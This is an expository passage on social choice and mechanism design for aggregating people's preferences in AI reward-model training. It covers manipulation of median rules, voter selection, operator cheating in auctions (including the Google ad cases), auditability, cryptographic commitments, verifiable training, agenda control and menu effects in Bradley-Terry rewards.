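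An endorsement vote can't settle which questionnaire was right, because each of the three results loses to another in a majority vote. (2, 2) beats (0, 0) by two votes to one, (2, 0) beats (2, 2) by the same margin, and (0, 0) beats (2, 0).

The Pessimistic Median of MLEs takes the median of the labelers' weights on each feature of a reward model. Suppose two features can each range from −1 to 1, and three labelers have the weights (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−1, 3). The median weights are (−1, −1), so the system sets both features low. If the designer instead takes the medians of each labeler's total and difference, the same preferences give 2 and 0, which correspond to weights of (1, 1), and the system sets both features high.

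However, the designer loses the guarantee of strategyproofness by turning the axes in this case. A labeler with a linear reward cares about the behaviour that the median weights lead to, not how close those weights are to her own. The theorem of Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore requires the attainable features to form a box with sides parallel to the axes. Relative to the turned axes, they form a diamond, and the first labeler can gain by lying. If she reports (1, −2), the median total stays at 2 but the median difference becomes 3, so the weights are (2.5, −0.5). The system then sets the first feature high and the second low, which is worth 0 to her, while the honest result was worth −2.

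Under the theorem, then, the designer can't turn the axes freely for a given box of attainable behaviours, although they could in the straight-line example. They can still add artificial votes, which change the number of labelers needed to set a feature high. With five labelers, adding three large positive artificial weights and one large negative one reduces that number from three to two. *Algorithmic Impact* finds a similar range of choice for linear rewards. Deciding each query by any vote in which extra support never hurts an option is strategyproof, and so is letting a randomly drawn participant decide everything.

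### Choosing who votes

The designer can also get a setting of 8 while using the plain median. Inviting two more people who want 10 moves the median of the best points from 5 to 8. This has the same effect as adding three artificial votes at 10 and one at 0, because the vote at 0 cancels one of the votes at 10. Leaving out the stakeholders at 1 and 3 also gives 8.

A designer may be able to change the result by choosing whether each person or each department gets a vote, without picking voters by their opinions. Suppose a company has one department of 60 people who want a setting of 3, and four departments of 10 people each who want 8. If everyone votes, the median is 3. If each department sends one representative, the reports are 3, 8, 8, 8 and 8, and the median is 8. Both ways of voting are common in organisations, and nobody has a reason to lie under either.

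Computer scientists have asked whether elections might be protected from this kind of interference if it is hard to calculate how to interfere. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, study an election chair who knows all the voters' preferences and can add or remove a limited number of voters. Under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first places wins, the chair can quickly work out whether this could make a favourite win. Under approval voting, or a rule that elects only a Condorcet winner, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. But under all three rules, the chair can quickly work out how to stop a disliked candidate from winning.

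This kind of hardness offers little protection on the caution scale. To make 8 the median, the designer only has to sort everyone's best points and count how many people to add or leave out.

### Fixing the rule in advance

Making the designer fix the rule before anyone knows the stakeholders' preferences stops the designer from fitting the rule to a particular set of reports. But a designer who wants more caution can still choose a rule that tends to favor it.

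Suppose the designer knows only that each stakeholder's best point is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, independently of the others. The five rules in the first table then give average results of about 1.7, 3.3, 5, 6.7 and 8.3, so the designer can push the setting up or down without knowing anyone's best point. Putting all four artificial votes at 7 gives the designer even more control. The result is then exactly 7 unless all five best points fall on the same side of it, so the probability of getting 7 is 1 − 0.7⁵ − 0.3⁵, or about 83 per cent.

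A stricter safeguard would require the designer to derive the artificial votes from a published goal. *New Characterizations* calculates which strategyproof rule gives the highest expected welfare under various assumptions. If the goal is to minimise the squared distances between the result and the voters' best points, and all best points are equally likely, the four artificial votes should be at 2, 4, 6 and 8. This is also the only proportional strategyproof rule, meaning that if two of five voters want 10 and three want 0, the result is 4, whereas the plain median would give 0.

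With the original five stakeholders, this rule gives 5, and a moderate change in the designer's expectations makes little difference. If the designer thinks that a best point's likelihood rises in proportion to the setting, so that 8 is twice as likely as 4, then by my calculation the artificial votes move to about 3.1, 5.2, 7.0 and 8.6, and the result becomes 5.2. But a designer who claims to be almost certain that everyone wants about 8 can justify putting all four votes near 8, which makes the result about 8. The best rule also depends on the goal, and is always the plain median if the goal is to minimise plain distances instead of squared ones.

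Publishing the goal therefore helps only if outsiders can also check the designer's expectations. In AI training, it may also be hard to find a time when the preferences are really unknown, because a developer often has comparisons from earlier versions of the system. The commitment would also have to cover the features and how voters are recruited, since a designer who can still change either one can influence the result without changing the rule.

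### Letting the voters choose the rule

The designer could instead let the stakeholders vote on the rule. If they know one another's best points, however, this amounts to voting on the result, because each stakeholder favours the rule that produces her own best point. Suppose they choose among the five rules in the first table, arranged by the number of artificial votes at 10. Using the rule with three artificial votes at 10, they choose that same rule, and the setting is 8. Using the plain median, they choose the plain median, and the setting is 5. Each of the five rules would win if it were used for this first vote, so the result still depends on which one the designer uses.

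The same thing can happen with familiar voting rules. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2006) gives an example with 19 voters and four options.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, c, b, d |
| 4 | b, a, c, d |
| 5 | c, a, b, d |
| 6 | d, b, a, c |

The Borda rule elects a, and any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner elects b. A run-off between the two options with the most first places elects c, and plurality voting elects d. If the voters rank these four rules by their results, each rule elects itself when it is used to choose among the four.

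Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, asks which rules would always pass this test. A rule is *universally self-selective* if it elects itself whatever strict rankings the voters hold and whatever finite list of rival rules it faces. Voters judge rules only by their results, so they are indifferent between rules that give the same result, and a rule passes if it wins under at least one way of breaking these ties. Koray proves that only dictatorships pass when the rule and its rivals are neutral, meaning they treat all options alike, and the rule elects any option that everyone ranks first.

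The Borda rule fails to select itself in another of Koray and Slinko's examples. The first two of three voters rank five options a, b, c, d, e, and the third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. With four points for a first place, three for a second and so on, b beats a by 9 points to 8. Suppose the only rival rule makes the first voter a dictator, which would elect a. The first two voters prefer a to b, so a Borda vote between the two rules goes two to one for the dictatorship.

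The test is very hard to pass because the rivals can include absurd rules. Koray and Slinko show that some non-dictatorial rules pass if the rivals must be efficient, but then somebody has to decide which rivals the voters may consider. Testing a rule against one rival at a time doesn't help. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) proves that a neutral rule that passes against every single rival also passes against every longer list of rivals, so again only dictatorships pass.

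The same paper has a more encouraging result for cases that always have a Condorcet winner. Majority rule is then the only rule that passes and is also neutral, treats all voters alike and respects unanimity. For the five stakeholders, this favours the plain median. But neutrality already excludes the rules a designer would use to push the setting up or down, which are those with more artificial votes at one end than the other.

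*Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) sets a weaker test. It covers votes between the status quo and a change, where each rule is a quota s, the number of votes needed for the change. Every such quota is strategyproof. A quota is *self-stable* if, for every alternative quota, fewer than s voters prefer the alternative. A quota can therefore be self-stable without winning a contest against its rivals.

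When voters consider the quota, they don't yet know which changes they will support. Voter i will support a change with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, and gets a payoff of 1 if the result is the one she wants and 0 otherwise. This uncertainty is essential because, as Barberà and Jackson point out, voters who already know which side they are on can't change the result by changing the quota. If supporters of a change have enough votes to pass it, they can also block a higher quota. If they don't, they can't lower the quota either.

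If all voters are equally likely to support a change and the number of voters is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable quota. In more divided groups, simple majority may not be self-stable. Suppose four of ten voters will each support a change with probability 0.01, and the other six with probability 0.99. The four cautious voters like a quota of 8 best, and the other six like a quota of 4 best. Under a simple majority, which takes six votes, the six can lower the quota to 4, but the four cautious voters then have enough votes to raise it again. Only quotas of 7 and 8 are self-stable.

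Some groups have no self-stable quota. In Barberà and Jackson's example, five voters have probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 3/8 and 3/16. The first three prefer a quota of 2, the fourth prefers 3 and the fifth prefers 4. Under a quota of 2, the last two voters can raise it to 3, and the first three can then lower it back to 2. Quotas of 1, 4 and 5 aren't self-stable either.

Barberà and Jackson show that a separate, higher quota for changing the rules solves the stability problem. Simple majority for ordinary decisions is self-stable in every group if changing it requires unanimity. But many other quotas are also stable under unanimity. In the group of ten, if the quota starts between 4 and 8, the six voters who favour change would veto any increase and the four cautious voters would veto any decrease. The group would therefore keep whichever of these quotas the designer chose.

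## How an operator can depart from the announced rule, and what binds it

A designer who has announced a rule may not follow it. Auctions show the problem most clearly, because the gain from cheating is obvious for the operator, meaning whoever runs the rule. In a *second-price auction*, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The rule is strategyproof. A bidder's own bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, so she does best to bid what the item is worth to her.

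Suppose the bids in a second-price auction are 10 and 6, so the winner should pay 6. The operator invents a bid of 9.99 and charges her 9.99. She can't tell, because an honest auction in which someone else had bid 9.99 would have looked the same to her. By bidding honestly, she also told the operator how much it could charge. Bidders who expect this will bid less than the item is worth to them, which the rule was meant to prevent.

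In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) quote a Connecticut auctioneer's admission about a trusting elderly customer who used to mail him high bids. The auctioneer charged the man his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was far lower.

### Credible mechanisms

Akbarpour and Li assume that the operator communicates privately with each participant. Participant i observes the messages she exchanges with the operator and some features of the outcome, such as whether she won and what she paid. Call this observation oᵢ. A departure from the rules is *safe* if, whatever the participants' true types θ, each participant i could have observed the same thing under an honest operator, for some types θ̂₋ᵢ of the others:

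oᵢ(departure; θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) = oᵢ(rules; θᵢ, θ̂₋ᵢ).

In the example, the innocent explanation θ̂₋ᵢ is a rival who values the item at 9.99. A mechanism is *credible* if the operator expects to do at least as well by following the rules as by any safe departure.

The operator can also cheat through its messages, before there is any outcome. Suppose a middleman earns a 10 per cent commission on a sale. The seller asks for 100, and the middleman tells the buyer the price is 130. If the buyer accepts, the middleman keeps the extra 30, and everything each side has seen could have come from an honest sale.

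### The auction trilemma

Akbarpour and Li study auctions that maximise the seller's expected revenue and in which only the winner pays. Bidders' values are private and drawn independently from the same distribution. An auction is *static* if each bidder acts exactly once, without learning anything about what the others have done. No auction in this class is all three of static, strategyproof and credible, but three familiar formats each have two of these properties.

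| Auction | Static | Strategyproof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price: the highest bidder pays her own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending: the price rises until one bidder is left | No | Yes | Yes |

The first-price auction is credible because the winner knows her own bid and would notice if the auctioneer charged her any other amount. It isn't strategyproof, since a bidder who bids her full value gains nothing by winning.

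In an ascending auction, the operator has no incentive to invent rival bidders, even if it telephones each bidder separately and could therefore do so. Suppose values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12. A single bidder accepts a price p with probability (12 − p)/12, so expected revenue is p(12 − p)/12, which is highest at a minimum price, or reserve, of 6. The bidder who values the item at 6 quits when the price passes 6. The operator now knows only that the other bidder's value is between 6 and 12. If it invents a rival to push the price to 7, she stays with probability 5/6, and the expected revenue is 5.83. If it pushes the price to 9.99, the expected revenue is about 3.35. It does best to stop at 6, which she is certain to pay, because it never learned that she would have paid 10.

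This depends on the reserve. Without one, the price might stop at 2, and pushing it to 6 would then bring in 3.6 on average. Akbarpour and Li prove the general result by contradiction. Honest bidding remains a bidder's best strategy under any safe departure from an ascending auction, so if such a departure were profitable, the operator could announce it as the rule and earn more. But the original auction already earns as much as possible.

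The trilemma is more restrictive when the seller's cost is private. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, prove that no static profit-maximising auction is then credible, not even the first-price auction. In their example, each of two bidders values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller's cost is 0 or 0.7. To maximise profit, a seller with a cost of 0 should set a reserve of 1 and let bidders offer 1 or 5/3, while a seller with a cost of 0.7 should set a reserve of 2. Suppose the seller's cost is 0 and the first bidder has offered 5/3. The seller can now tell the second bidder that the reserve is 2. Half the time the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller accepts the first offer, so its expected revenue rises from 1.67 to 1.83. Neither bidder can detect this, because either reserve could have been genuine.

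The ascending auction is still credible in this setting because the seller always prefers to go back to the first bidder and continue the contest. Announcing the reserve publicly makes the first-price auction credible again, although Banchio and colleagues note that the seller might still collude with a bidder beforehand.

### Google's advertising auctions

Google sells advertising through automatic auctions in which an advertiser normally sees only her own bids, results and prices. Lawsuits in the United States have produced court findings, trial evidence and unproven allegations about how Google ran these auctions.

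In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had charged above-competitive prices for search text ads, in passages quoted in the US Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. The Current, a trade publication, reports that he also found that Google tried to raise prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary "noise" in the auctions.

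AdExchanger's *The DOJ Wins Its Search Antitrust Case Against Google* describes an email from the trial evidence in which a Google vice-president, discussing second-price search auctions, joked about having to tell advertisers that "we randomly disable you if you don't bid high enough".

A trial slide from the US Department of Justice (2023) describes the closest case to the invented bid. It presents the government's argument, not a finding, that Google inflated the rank of the runner-up's ad and then charged the winner enough to match the inflated rank. In the slide's example, the winner's ad has a rank of 32 and the runner-up's has a rank of 20. If an ad's rank were its bid multiplied by a quality score, and the winner's score were 4, she should pay 20/4 = 5. Inflating the runner-up's rank to 28 would make her pay 28/4 = 7.

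In a second case, about the technology that places ads on other companies' websites, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had maintained an illegal monopoly. The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Prevails in Landmark Antitrust Case Against Google* (2025) mentions "auction manipulation" only as an allegation in the complaint. Competitors have since made more detailed allegations in their own lawsuits. PubMatic's *Amended Complaint* (2026) claims that Google used a programme called Project Poirot to thwart rival exchanges. According to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*, a complaint by Index Exchange alleges that Poirot cut the bids sent to rivals by up to 90 per cent, while Google's own exchange received them in full. The Index Exchange complaint also alleges that Google could see the winning bid before making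 its own. A client would find it hard to detect either a lowered bid or an invented runner-up from her own results.

The government asked the court to make Google publish its auction code so that outsiders could check it, according to Digiday's *Why Google’s ad business escaped a breakup*. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Judge Brinkema did not order this. The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* reports that she chose an internal compliance monitor and six years of restrictions on Google's conduct, and that Google plans to appeal against her liability ruling. Published code would have shown which rule Google claimed to run. To check a particular auction, an outsider would also have needed the bids and evidence that Google had run that code on them.

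### A false result from secret ballots

The VCG payments that Sun and colleagues use to keep groups honest have the same weakness as a second-price auction, because they depend on other people's reports. In the two-labeler example, labeler 2's presence changes the system's answer from b to a. Labeler 1 loses a quarter of a point as a result, so labeler 2 should pay 1/4. The provider could claim that labeler 1 lost 0.49. Answer a would still be the right choice under the false report, and labeler 2 could not tell that she had overpaid.

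Voting without payments gives the operator even more freedom. Suppose the five stakeholders cast secret ballots of 1, 3, 5, 8 and 9 for the planner's caution setting, and the operator announces a median of 8 instead of 5. The stakeholder who voted for 1 knows only her own ballot and the announced result, which is consistent with the other four all having voted for 8. The same is true for every stakeholder and every possible setting, so the operator could even announce 7, which nobody voted for.

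Collecting votes in stages, the way bids are collected in an ascending auction, would not help. An auctioneer who pushes the price too high loses the sale, but a stakeholder can't opt out of the planner's setting, so an operator that wants the setting to be 8 risks nothing by announcing 8.

To refute the announcement, the stakeholders at 1, 3 and 5 must pool their ballots. Three of the five ballots are then known to be 5 or lower, so the median can't be 8. Even a group of four can't refute it if one of these three is missing, because the missing ballot might have been an 8.

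Grigoryan and Möller (2024), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, turn this into a general measure. A group *detects* a false outcome if no reports by people outside it could have led the rule to give its members what they received. For a given set of reports, the *auditability index* is the smallest n such that, for every false outcome, some group of at most n people detects it. The worst-case index is the highest value over all possible reports.

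| Rule, with N participants | Worst-case index |
|---|---|
| Dictatorship, with two options | 1 |
| First-price auction | 2 |
| Majority vote on two options, N odd | (N + 1)/2 |
| Second-price auction | N |

A lower index means the operator is easier to catch. Credibility concerns only departures that benefit the operator and no individual can notice. The index covers every departure, including honest mistakes, and allows for people sharing what they know.

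The median has the same index as majority rule. Fewer than half of the voters cannot refute an announced result by pooling their ballots, because the remaining ballots could all equal that result, which would make it the median. If the announced result is too high, the voters at or below the true median form a majority that can refute it. If it is too low, the voters at or above the true median can. Larger lies are easier to expose because more groups can refute them. If 70 of 101 ballots are below the announced result, any 51 of those 70 voters are enough.

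A majority vote by five people to accept or reject an endorsement also takes three of them to audit in the worst case. Grigoryan and Möller prove that no rule for two options that treats voters alike has a lower index than majority rule, and that only a dictatorship has an index of 1. Requiring unanimity raises the worst case to five, because if everyone accepts and the operator announces a rejection, all of them have to compare ballots to prove it false. A single dissenter can still expose a false claim that everyone accepted.

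The index also affects what an outside auditor can prove. If the auditor sees each ballot independently with probability 0.9, it can refute the false 8 with probability 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. In a second-price auction with 100 bidders, it might have to see every bid to prove that the price was false, and the probability of that is about 0.003 per cent. A sample can still make a false result look very unlikely, but the index covers only conclusive proof.

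Such checks matter in practice. Grigoryan and Möller describe an audit of more than 18,200 elementary-school admissions in Chicago, in which nearly 6,900 failed. Some principals had broken the rules knowingly, and many didn't know all of them.

Many American school districts have replaced Immediate Acceptance with Deferred Acceptance, which is strategyproof. Two applicants can expose any departure from Immediate Acceptance, but some departures from Deferred Acceptance stay hidden unless all applicants pool their information. Strategyproofness doesn't always make auditing harder, though. *Auditability in School Choice* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2024) finds that two applicants are also enough under Serial Dictatorship, a strategyproof rule that lets applicants choose in a fixed order.

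### Committing to ballots

The operator could make itself easier to audit by publishing the ballots without names. To support a result of 8, it might publish 1, 3, 8, 8 and 9, but the stakeholder who voted 5 would see that her ballot was missing. This check fails if two stakeholders voted 5 and only one 5 appears, because each may think it is hers. If the operator publishes the list before voting ends, early ballots can also influence later ones.

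A *cryptographic commitment* solves both problems. It works like a sealed envelope that everyone can see:

1. Each stakeholder picks a ballot and a long random number, and uses a standard function to compute a short fingerprint of the two together.
2. She signs the fingerprint and posts it publicly. The fingerprint hides her ballot. The random number is essential here, since otherwise anyone could compute the fingerprints of all eleven possible settings and compare them with hers.
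3. When all five fingerprints are up, the stakeholders reveal their ballots and random numbers.
4. Anyone can recompute the fingerprints and the median. Nobody can change a ballot after step 2, because finding another ballot and random number with the same fingerprint is computationally infeasible.

The operator might still invent participants. In an auction, it could commit to fake bids of 7, 9, 11 and 13, wait until the real bids of 10 and 6 are open, and then refuse to open the 11 and the 13. The winner would pay 9. In 2020, Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg proposed requiring a deposit with each bid, which the bidder loses by refusing to open it. A lost deposit must not go back to the operator. The operator then risks losing a deposit on each fake bid before it knows the real bids, a risk similar to that of pushing up the price in an ascending auction.

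Ferreira and Weinberg prove that this two-round auction can be strategyproof, credible and revenue-maximising if very high values are rare enough. It avoids the trilemma by using a second round and assuming that the operator can't break the cryptography. For some distributions of values, however, the auction is not credible. A vote among five named stakeholders needs no deposits to keep out invented voters, because a public list of eligible voters is enough.

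Opening the ballots reveals how everyone voted, which may expose stakeholders to pressure. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this by letting a checker confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. If the operator alone learns the ballots, it can publish the result 5 with a proof that at least three of the committed ballots are 5 or lower and at least three are 5 or higher. These two facts make 5 the median. The operator can't prove the corresponding statement for 8, because only two ballots are 8 or higher. A single stakeholder can check the result without learning anyone else's vote.

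### What a reward model would require

Training a system on people's comparisons gives the operator many more opportunities to depart from its announced procedure than counting five ballots does.

| Item | Departure to prevent | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Dropping labelers after seeing their answers | A list of labelers, published before they answer |
| Comparison pairs | Discarding pairs with inconvenient answers | A commitment to every pair and to who judges it |
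| Answers | Altering or inventing answers | A signed commitment from each labeler |
| Code and starting model | Replacing the median with an average | A commitment to the code, settings and model |
| Random choices | Repeating the training until the result suits | A random seed drawn jointly after everything else is fixed |
| Training run | Using other data, or editing the model afterwards | A proof that this code, data and seed give this model |
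| Deployed system | Running a different model | A proof that answers come from the trained model |

An operator can influence the result by choosing the random seed, and this is easy to overlook. Training usually involves chance, for example in the order of the data. If one run in 20 gives the behaviour the operator wants, an operator that tries 100 seeds has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one such run. Every run follows the announced code exactly, so a proof that the chosen run did so would be valid.

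Most of these commitments take very little computation. The operator can combine the fingerprints of a million answers into one, and a labeler then needs only about 20 other fingerprints to check that her answer is included.

Part of the computation also takes little work to verify. In the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, each labeler's estimated weights minimise a bowl-shaped function, so any point where the function is flat is a minimum. A checker only needs to confirm that the function is flat at the published weights, which takes one sum over the labeler's comparisons, and then recompute the medians. Training a large neural network, either as the reward model or as the policy, takes much more computation to verify, because there is no such shortcut for showing that the network came from the announced procedure.

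### How far verifiable training has come

The most direct check is to repeat the training. This used to fail even with honest operators, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and the differences grow over a long run. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh showed how to record the rounding decisions so that an auditor can reproduce a run exactly. They did this across three types of graphics processor, for networks with up to 117 million parameters (adjustable numbers). But the auditor has to see the training data and needs roughly as much computing power as the operator.

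A zero-knowledge proof of training would keep the data private and be quick to check. Kaizen, a system published by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues in 2024, produces such proofs for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. Checking a proof takes about 0.13 seconds, however long the training was. Producing one takes about 15 minutes for each training step of 16 examples.

At that speed, proving one pass over 100,000 comparisons would take about 65 days. A reward model with 7 billion parameters is 700 times as large, so if proving time grew only in proportion to size, the proof would take about 125 years on the same hardware. Faster methods and more machines would reduce this, and 2024 figures are probably too pessimistic for 2026. Even a hundredfold speedup would leave more than a year of proving for one pass over a fairly small data set.

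A faster alternative is to use specialised processors that can sign a statement of which code they ran, with little loss of speed. Stakeholders then have to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip instead of a mathematical proof. For the planner's caution, the operator could sensibly prove in full that it computed the median of the ballots correctly, and rely on repeated training or signed hardware statements for the rest.

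### Proofs about a hidden rule

An operator can even prove that it followed a rule without disclosing the rule. Ran Canetti, Amos Fiat and Yannai Gonczarowski developed this idea in *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms* (2023). The operator first commits to a rule and proves that the rule has a desired property, such as strategyproofness. After the participants report their preferences, the operator proves that the result follows from the committed rule. A seller could use this to make a binding offer without revealing the lowest price it would accept. As Grigoryan and Möller explain, this method protects the operator's privacy, while most work on cryptography in auctions protects the privacy of the participants.

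Applied to the planner, the method could certify a result that the operator chose in advance. Suppose the operator secretly commits to the rule with four artificial votes at 7, which usually gives 7. It proves that the rule takes the median of the ballots and four fixed numbers, so the stakeholders know that they can safely vote honestly. They vote, the result is 7, and the operator proves that it followed the rule. Both proofs are correct, but the operator had nearly determined the result by choosing that particular strategyproof rule. If it had to publish the rule before the vote, the stakeholders could see the four votes at 7 and object to them, but a proof that the operator followed the rule still wouldn't show whether 7 was a fair place to put them.

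## How the agenda setter selects a result by selecting the options

Suppose the stakeholders accept the rule as fair and can check that the operator follows it. They still want caution settings of 1, 3, 5, 8 and 9, and nobody has influenced or deceived them. But they can vote only on the settings the agenda setter offers.

### One proposal and a fallback

The planner currently runs at 1. The agenda setter wants 9 and can put one proposal to a majority vote. If the stakeholders reject it, the setting stays at 1.

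The stakeholder at 5 decides the vote. The current setting is four points below her best point, so she accepts any higher setting below 9. The setter proposes 8.9, and it passes with the votes of the stakeholders at 5, 8 and 9. All five vote sincerely, and none could do better by lying, because majority rule on two options is strategyproof. A setting of 5 would have beaten 8.9 by three votes to two, but only the setter can make proposals.

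*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses this situation for public budgets. The setter is an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants to spend as much as possible and may sincerely believe that the community needs it. Romer and Rosenthal prove that if the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it further never reduces the spending that voters approve and may increase it. On the caution scale, a fallback of q below 5 lets the setter get anything less than 10 − q, up to the 9 the setter wants. With a fallback of 4, the setter can get at most just under 6, and with a fallback of 5, nothing above 5 can pass.

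Voters may therefore be better off if the setter can make some changes without their approval. If the setter could raise the caution from 1 to 4 alone and needed a vote only to go further, the result would be just under 6. The stakeholders at 1, 3 and 5 would all prefer that to 8.9, which the setter can get when every increase needs approval because rejecting its proposal would leave the caution at 1.

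Romer and Rosenthal suggest testing the theory on Oregon's school budgets. A school board there needed voters' approval for any budget above a legal limit, which depended on what the district had spent in 1916 and grew by 6 per cent a year. In many districts the limit was zero. If the theory is right, districts with low limits should spend more than otherwise similar districts with high ones. They were still preparing that test when they published the paper.

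The median voter decides the result on the caution scale because each stakeholder minds a step up as much as a step down, but she doesn't always decide it in other cases. In Romer and Rosenthal's example of three voters and a new bridge, the decisive voter changes several times as the condition of the old bridge improves. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a new one so expensive that all three would rather have a cheaper one. Similarly, if the planner's fallback were 0 and the setter wanted as much caution as possible, a proposal of 9.9 would pass, although all five stakeholders would prefer 9.

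In the budget model the law fixes the fallback, but an AI developer may be able to choose it. The setter can get exactly 9 by announcing that a rejected planner will run at 0. An endorsement vote is therefore evidence only that a majority prefers the proposal to the fallback, so interpreting the result requires knowing the fallback.

### The order of the votes

With three or more options, the setter can also choose the order in which people vote on them. Suppose one voter ranks three options a, b, c, a second ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Majorities then prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Under the *amendment procedure*, which the US Congress and the British parliament use, voters first choose between two options, then between the winner and the next option.

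| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| b against c | b | b against a | a |
| c against a | c | c against b | b |
| a against b | a | a against c | c |

The setter can make any option win by keeping it for the last vote.

Such cycles can't arise on the caution scale, because the stakeholders' preferences are single-peaked and a majority prefers 5 to any other setting. Under the amendment procedure, 5 wins whatever order the settings are voted on. But many European parliaments use the *successive procedure*, under which voters consider one option at a time and adopt the first that a majority prefers to all the remaining options. Suppose the setter lists the settings in the order 5, 3, 1, 8, 9, and every stakeholder votes sincerely. Only one stakeholder prefers 5 to all the others, so 5 fails in the first round even though it is the Condorcet winner. Then 3 and 1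 fail with two votes each, and 8 beats 9 by four votes to one.

Cycles become common when options differ in more than one respect. Suppose the planner has one caution setting for money and another for personal data, and three stakeholders have best points (3, 3), (7, 3) and (3, 7). Each prefers settings closer to her own best point, measured by straight-line distance. The planner starts at (5, 5), and the proposal in each row of the table replaces the setting in the row above.

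| Setting | Squared distance from stakeholder 1 | From stakeholder 2 | From stakeholder 3 | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 8 | 8 | 8 | Starting point |
| (5, 2) | 5 | 5 | 29 | 1 and 2 |
| (7, 5) | 20 | 4 | 20 | 2 and 3 |
| (0, 6) | 18 | 58 | 10 | 1 and 3 |
| (1, 0) | 13 | 45 | 53 | 1 and 2 |
| (9, 9) | 72 | 40 | 40 | 2 and 3 |

After five majority votes, the planner runs at (9, 9), which all three stakeholders like less than the original setting of (5, 5). To keep this result, the agenda setter must then stop the voting, because a proposal to return to (5, 5) would pass unanimously.

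McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that a setter can select the result by selecting the options under quite general conditions. The theorem covers majority votes in two or more dimensions by sincere voters, who prefer the option with the shortest straight-line distance to their own ideal point. Its main condition, as *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* explains, is that there is no equilibrium, which would be an option that no other can defeat. A chain of majority votes then leads from any option to any other. An equilibrium requires an unusual symmetry, such as four voters in opposite pairs around a fifth.

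*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the earlier result beyond preferences based on straight-line distance. It assumes only that preferences vary continuously and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Under those conditions, a setter can generally reach virtually any point, even when there is an alternative that every voter prefers.

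A setter working from a fixed list of options can easily calculate the right order. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, give a fast method for each procedure:

- For the amendment procedure, draw an arrow from each option to every option it beats. The setter's favourite can win exactly when the arrows lead from it, directly or through other options, to every other option. If they do, the setter can take the options in the reverse order of a suitable chain, so that the favourite comes last.
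- For the successive procedure, put the favourite at the end of the list. Then keep adding, in front of the options already listed, any option that a majority does not prefer to all of them. The favourite can win exactly when every option finds a place.

With 1,000 voters and 100 options, either calculation takes on the order of ten million simple steps, which a computer can do almost instantly.

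But when Bredereck and colleagues applied these methods to real voting data, they found that the setter could rarely change the winner. For the amendment procedure, a Condorcet winner would explain this, since it wins in any order. Feld, Grofman and Miller give another reason to doubt that setters have unlimited power. They argue that a result is much easier to move towards the middle of the voters' best points than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre. In the example with two settings, the setter had to propose (0, 6) and then (1, 0) on the way to (9, 9), and stakeholders might well have questioned those proposals.

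These findings are reassuring when the agenda setter has to work from a short list drawn up by other people, but less so when the agenda setter is an AI developer. A developer can produce thousands of versions of a system and show voters only those that lead, one vote at a time, to the result it wants.

### Options that nobody will choose

A setter who can't control the order may be able to change the result by adding or removing options. Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, finds that under the amendment procedure a computer can quickly work out which options to add or remove to make the setter's favourite win. Under the successive procedure this calculation is hard in general, although that procedure is more vulnerable to changes in the order.

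The standard way of learning a reward from comparisons depends heavily on the menu. With unlimited data, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks answers by their Borda scores, and the proof that Halpern and colleagues give shows where the menu enters. At the best-fitting scores, no small change to an answer's reward r(y) can improve the fit, and this requires

Borda(y) = the average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

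Here z is a comparison answer drawn at random from the menu, and σ(t) is the Bradley-Terry probability that an answer whose reward is t points higher is preferred. The right-hand side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Both sides are averages over the comparison answers, so the setter can change the rewards by changing those answers, even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

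Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 40 per cent prefer B. The setter adds B′, a copy of B with a spelling mistake. Everyone likes B′ slightly less than B, so the majority's ranking is A, B, B′ and the minority's is B, B′, A. The table gives each answer's average share of the vote in head-to-head comparisons with the other answers on the menu.

| Menu | Score of A | Score of B | Score of B′ |
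|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| A, B and B′ | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Adding B′, a bad copy of B, puts B ahead. B wins every comparison with B′, and the model counts those easy wins as evidence that B is a good answer.

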